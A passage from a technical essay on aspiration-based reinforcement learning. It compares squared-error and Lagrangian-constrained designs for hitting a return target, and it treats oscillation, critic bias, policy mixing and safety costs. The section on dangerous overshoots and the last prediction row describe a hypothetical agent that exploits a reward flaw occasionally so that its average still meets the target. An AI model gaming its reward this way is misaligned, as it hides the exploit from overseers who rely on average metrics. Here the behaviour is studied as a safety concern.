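There is no floor at zero. A positive λ penalizes return and a negative λ rewards it.

Suppose F is saved energy, and each unit of return uses one unit of energy. In the one-variable model, where x is now the return, the equations become:

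ẋ = −1 − λ

λ̇ = α(x − T)

Together they give ẍ = −α(x − T), the same frictionless oscillator as for a cost limit, but centered on λ = −1. Training in discrete steps is worse than with a cost limit, where the floor on λ eventually stopped the swings from growing. Here only curvature or the limits of the achievable return can stop them. If both updates use old values, with a policy step size of 1 and α = 0.01, a swing of 1 grows to 100 in about 930 updates. A proportional term should damp the oscillation, because Stooke and colleagues originally derived its effect for equality constraints. An F with enough curvature should also help, which is consistent with ξ-PPO holding reward-model scores near their targets while staying close to the original model.

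At the start of training, an agent's return is usually far below T, so λ becomes increasingly negative while the agent is still learning the task. If the shortfall averages 25 over the first 200 updates, λ falls by 50 at α = 0.01. To reverse that fall, the return must exceed the target by a total of 5,000 across updates, for example by 20 for 250 updates. The first large overshoot should therefore be upward, which is the direction an aspiration-based agent is supposed to avoid. A lower bound on λ would reduce this overshoot.

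*Value constrained model-free continuous control* (Bohez, Abdolmaleki and colleagues, 2019) tested a setup close to the constrained design. A simulated four-legged robot, the Minitaur, was trained to use as little power as possible while keeping its return above a minimum. The reward was forward speed, so the minimum return corresponded to a target speed. With a single multiplier and a target of 0.5 m/s, the robot swung widely during training between walking too slowly on little power and too fast on a lot, though it eventually converged. With a separate multiplier for each state, computed by a neural network, the speed stayed much closer to the target.

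For targets between 0.1 and 0.5 m/s, the constrained agents ended up 0.01 to 0.05 m/s too fast, on average over four seeds. When the robot instead received an unlimited reward for speed minus a fixed penalty on power, it either stood still or ran at about 1.25 m/s, depending on the penalty. A single network that received the target as an input did about as well as the separate constrained agents for targets within its training range. With a target of 0.6 m/s, outside that range, it was 0.04 m/s too slow and used 774 watts, compared with 361 watts for a target of 0.5 m/s.

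A minimum return acts as a target only if the second objective pulls the return down to it. Bohez and colleagues also trained a simulated humanoid with a minimum average reward of 0.9 out of 1. When it had to walk, moving more slowly saved effort, and the average in the second half of the episode was 0.903. When it only had to stand, a higher reward took little effort, and the average was 0.998. *Discovering Policies with DOMiNO* (2022) similarly rewards a set of policies for differing from one another while each keeps at least a specified fraction of the best policy's return. Its weights on return and diversity both stay between 0 and 1, so training can stop rewarding return but can never penalize it, as with µ-PPO.

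### The effect of a biased estimate

Both designs compare T with an estimate of the return. If the estimate is too high by b, they settle at a true return of T − b, because the squared-error correction vanishes and the constrained design's λ stops changing when the estimate equals T. With a target of 50 and a bias of 5, the true return is 45 while the training log shows 50. Changing the controller's gains affects how fast the estimate reaches 50 and how much it oscillates, but detecting the bias requires an independent measurement, such as the average return over new episodes.

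Cost critics are often biased. In *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) compared estimates from the cost critics of CPO and the PID method with average discounted costs over 1,000 episodes. The estimates were consistently too low during training, because a policy that minimizes a noisy estimate favors actions whose errors happen to be negative. If five actions all have a true cost of 50 and the errors have a standard deviation of 5, the lowest estimate averages 44.2. Later estimates build on earlier ones, so the bias can accumulate.

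Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, found that SAC with a multiplier severely underestimated cost and frequently violated the constraint. Like Dumas, they note that maximizing return only requires estimates that rank the actions correctly. The multiplier update, however, compares the cost estimate itself with a threshold, and a return target requires the same comparison for the return estimate. *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026) reports an extreme case in which the estimates of a cost critic without a lower limit fell to about −800, although the true values lay between 0 and 100, and the return collapsed.

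PPO-Lagrangian and the PID rule set λ from measured episode costs, so the integral term keeps correcting the cost even if a biased critic distorts the policy updates. In these methods, critic bias explains violations during training better than a permanent offset. The T − b result applies in full when a critic estimates J.

For a return target, the direction of the bias should depend on whether training pushes the return up or down. If training pushes it up, the policy favors actions with overestimated returns, so b is positive and the true return ends below T. If training pushes it down, b is negative and the true return ends above T. In the constrained design, the sign of λ at the solution therefore suggests whether the true return will end above or below T.

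Even measured returns can be misleading if the agent explores during training but not afterwards. Suppose exploration reduces the return by 5. If training brings the exploring agent to the target of 50, the deployed agent, which no longer explores, earns 55.

The available remedies suit limits better than targets because they deliberately add a margin to the cost estimate. Tracking a target requires an unbiased estimate, so a margin in either direction is an error. Wu and colleagues train several cost critics and overestimate the cost by using the critics' average plus a multiple of their standard deviation. They also add a quadratic penalty that keeps the policy in a smaller region, where the critics come to agree and the margin shrinks. Gao and colleagues add an artificial cost near states stored as unsafe in the agent's memory, and reduce it when the estimate gets too high.

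### Mixing two saved policies

Engineers can also hit an average without training a policy to produce it. If one saved policy has an expected cost of 30 and another has 18, choosing the first with probability 7/12 and the second with probability 5/12 gives:

(7/12) × 30 + (5/12) × 18 = 17.5 + 7.5 = 25

The same calculation works for returns. *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* (2019) describes drawing one policy at the start of an episode and using it until the end. *Reinforcement Learning with Convex Constraints* (2019) mixes policies this way to bring several expected quantities into a target region at once. Reaching a target for two quantities generally requires three policies, whose results form a triangle around the target. Dima and colleagues use the same geometry to choose their reference policies.

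The method benefits from oscillation during training, which produces policies on both sides of the target. Its accuracy depends on how accurately engineers measure each policy's average cost. If the cost of an episode has a standard deviation of 20 under each policy, testing each for 100 episodes gives the mixture's average a standard error of 1.4. Testing each for 400 episodes halves the standard error.

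Blending the two policies' action probabilities at every step doesn't have the same effect as drawing one policy for the whole episode. Suppose a robot gets a return of 10 if it passes an obstacle on one side and 0 if it changes direction halfway. One policy chooses left twice and the other chooses right twice. Drawing one policy for the episode always returns 10, but a fair coin toss at each of the two steps returns only 5 on average. *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form* (2024) gives the general reason, which is that the return is neither a convex nor a concave function of the policy. The averaged policy may not converge to the right policy even if the mixing weights converge to the right values.

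Mixing policies meets the target only on average over many episodes. In the example, each episode has an expected cost of either 30 or 18, and the random choice between policies alone adds a standard deviation of 5.9. Even if each policy always produced exactly its expected cost, it would take about 135 episodes for the average cost to fall within 1 of the target with 95% probability. *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (2023) acknowledges the same weakness for a minimum return, since the mixture can meet the minimum even when the policy drawn for a particular episode falls below it. Choosing policies with costs of 26 and 24 would reduce the added standard deviation to 1, but each policy's own variation would remain.

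Mutti, De Santi and colleagues (2022), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning*, show why the number of episodes matters. For an ordinary return, or a limit on average cost, optimizing over infinitely many episodes and optimizing the expected result of a few lead to the same policy. For nonlinear objectives the two can differ, and the squared error is a simple case. If G is the return of one episode, then:

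average of (G − T)² = (J − T)² + variance of G

An agent that minimizes the squared error of each episode will therefore accept a wrong average in exchange for less variation, much as DηN would always choose the closer of two returns.

If the environment is predictable enough, an agent can hit the target in every episode by keeping track of what it has earned. In one test by Ávila Pires and colleagues, a reward's value halved with every step of delay. The agent was asked for returns of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and smaller values. It waited until the reward was worth the requested amount and then collected it, with errors that rounded to zero. When rewards depend on chance, there may be no policy that hits the target every time, and engineers have to decide whether they care more about the average return or the spread of returns.

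### How returns differ from safety costs

Safety costs are often rare, which makes them unusually hard to regulate. A robot that spends one episode in 40 entirely in a hazard, as in the earlier example, has an expected cost of exactly 25. A batch of 30 episodes has a 47% chance of an average cost of zero, and otherwise the average is at least 33, so the multiplier is never updated with an estimate close to the true value. If return instead builds up steadily, with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 5 per episode, the batch average is within 2 of the true value more than 95% of the time. Some tasks also have rare rewards, but a designer who chooses the reward can often avoid them.

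Safety costs also conflict with the task, so the reward gives the agent an incentive to exceed the limit throughout training. The squared-error design has no such conflict. In the constrained design, engineers can choose a second objective that hardly depends on the return near T, which keeps the correct λ close to zero. The early shortfall could still move λ far from that value.

Finally, cost limits are often close to the lowest achievable cost. In the velocity tasks that Spoor and colleagues tested, costs ranged up to about 1,000, so a limit of 25 was at the bottom 2.5% of the range. A policy could end about 975 above the limit but only 25 below it, and few policies have costs that low. With a return target in the middle of the range, a policy can miss by a wide margin in either direction. The best policy under a constraint is also more likely to be a mixture when the limit is in the middle,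 and final costs in that study missed a limit of 400 by far more than a limit of 25. A mid-range target therefore favors the squared-error design, which accepts any policy with the right average, more than the constrained one.

The most important difference may be between training and deployment. A deployed policy usually no longer updates, so the multiplier can't make it oscillate. Engineers who train in simulation can test many saved policies and deploy one whose return is close to T, or a mixture of two. They need new episodes to confirm the choice, since the best measured result may be due to chance. Then even large oscillations during training may do no harm. But a fixed policy can't correct itself. If a slippery floor lowers its return to 10 below T, the return stays there unless the policy receives the remaining target as an input and can adjust during the episode. Agents that keep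 learning after deployment don't have this separation between training and use.

### When an overshoot is dangerous

A return above T is harmless if it reflects luck or a small, well-understood excess. A household robot that should bring home 21 apples but finds a crate of 30 at the market and brings that home has missed its target, but it hasn't done anything extreme. A temporary overshoot in simulation is also harmless if the final policy doesn't retain harmful behavior from it.

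Overshooting the target is more dangerous when the reward is an imperfect measure of what people want. Past a certain level, a higher return may then make the results worse, as with overoptimized reward models, so a target just below that level leaves little room for error. Overshoots are also more serious when the agent is learning in the real world, or when extra return uses up resources or causes irreversible changes.

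An overshoot can have lasting effects even if the return later comes back to T. Suppose honest behavior earns at most 60 per episode, a flaw in the reward lets the agent earn 1,000, and the target is 50. If a large negative λ drives the agent to discover the flaw, the agent can later meet the target by exploiting it in 5% of episodes and earning nothing in the rest. Its average return is then exactly 50, so neither the squared error nor the constraint penalizes the exploit. A second objective might, such as one that rewards similarity to human behavior. It is an open question whether neural agents would keep an exploit in this way, and measuring average return alone would not answer it.

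### Testable predictions

| Prediction | Ground | Confidence | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| With small gradient steps and up-to-date return estimates, the squared-error design settles without sustained oscillation. | The correction is proportional and vanishes at T. | High | Large swings persist after a tenfold cut in step size, with new episodes for every estimate. |
| With steps of fixed length, the squared-error design keeps moving back and forth across T. | The steps don't shrink with the error. | Medium | Halving the step length leaves the size of the swings unchanged. |
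| The constrained design oscillates under the integral update, and a proportional term damps it. | The equations match those for a cost limit, and the Minitaur's speed swung around its target. | High if F has little curvature, otherwise medium | Individual runs swing just as much with the proportional term as without it, across a range of gains. |
| In the constrained design, training that starts from a low return first overshoots upward. | λ accumulates the early shortfall. | Medium | Resetting λ when the return first reaches T doesn't reduce the overshoot. |
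| A constant bias b in the return estimate moves the final return to T − b at any stable gains. | Both designs stop correcting when the estimate equals T. | Very high | Adding 5 to every estimate doesn't lower the average return over 1,000 new episodes by about 5. |
| A mixture of two saved policies hits T on average but not in each episode. | Expected returns average linearly. | Very high | The average over many new episodes differs from T by more than measurement error allows. |
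| In the constrained design, final returns vary more across seeds for targets in the middle of the range than near its ends. | Policies with very different returns can be equally good at the correct λ. | Medium to low | Ten or more seeds per target show no greater spread in the middle. |
| An exploit that the agent discovers during an overshoot survives after the return comes back to T. | Occasional exploitation can produce the right average. | Low | In a task with a deliberately planted flaw, agents that found it stop using it once their return settles at T. |
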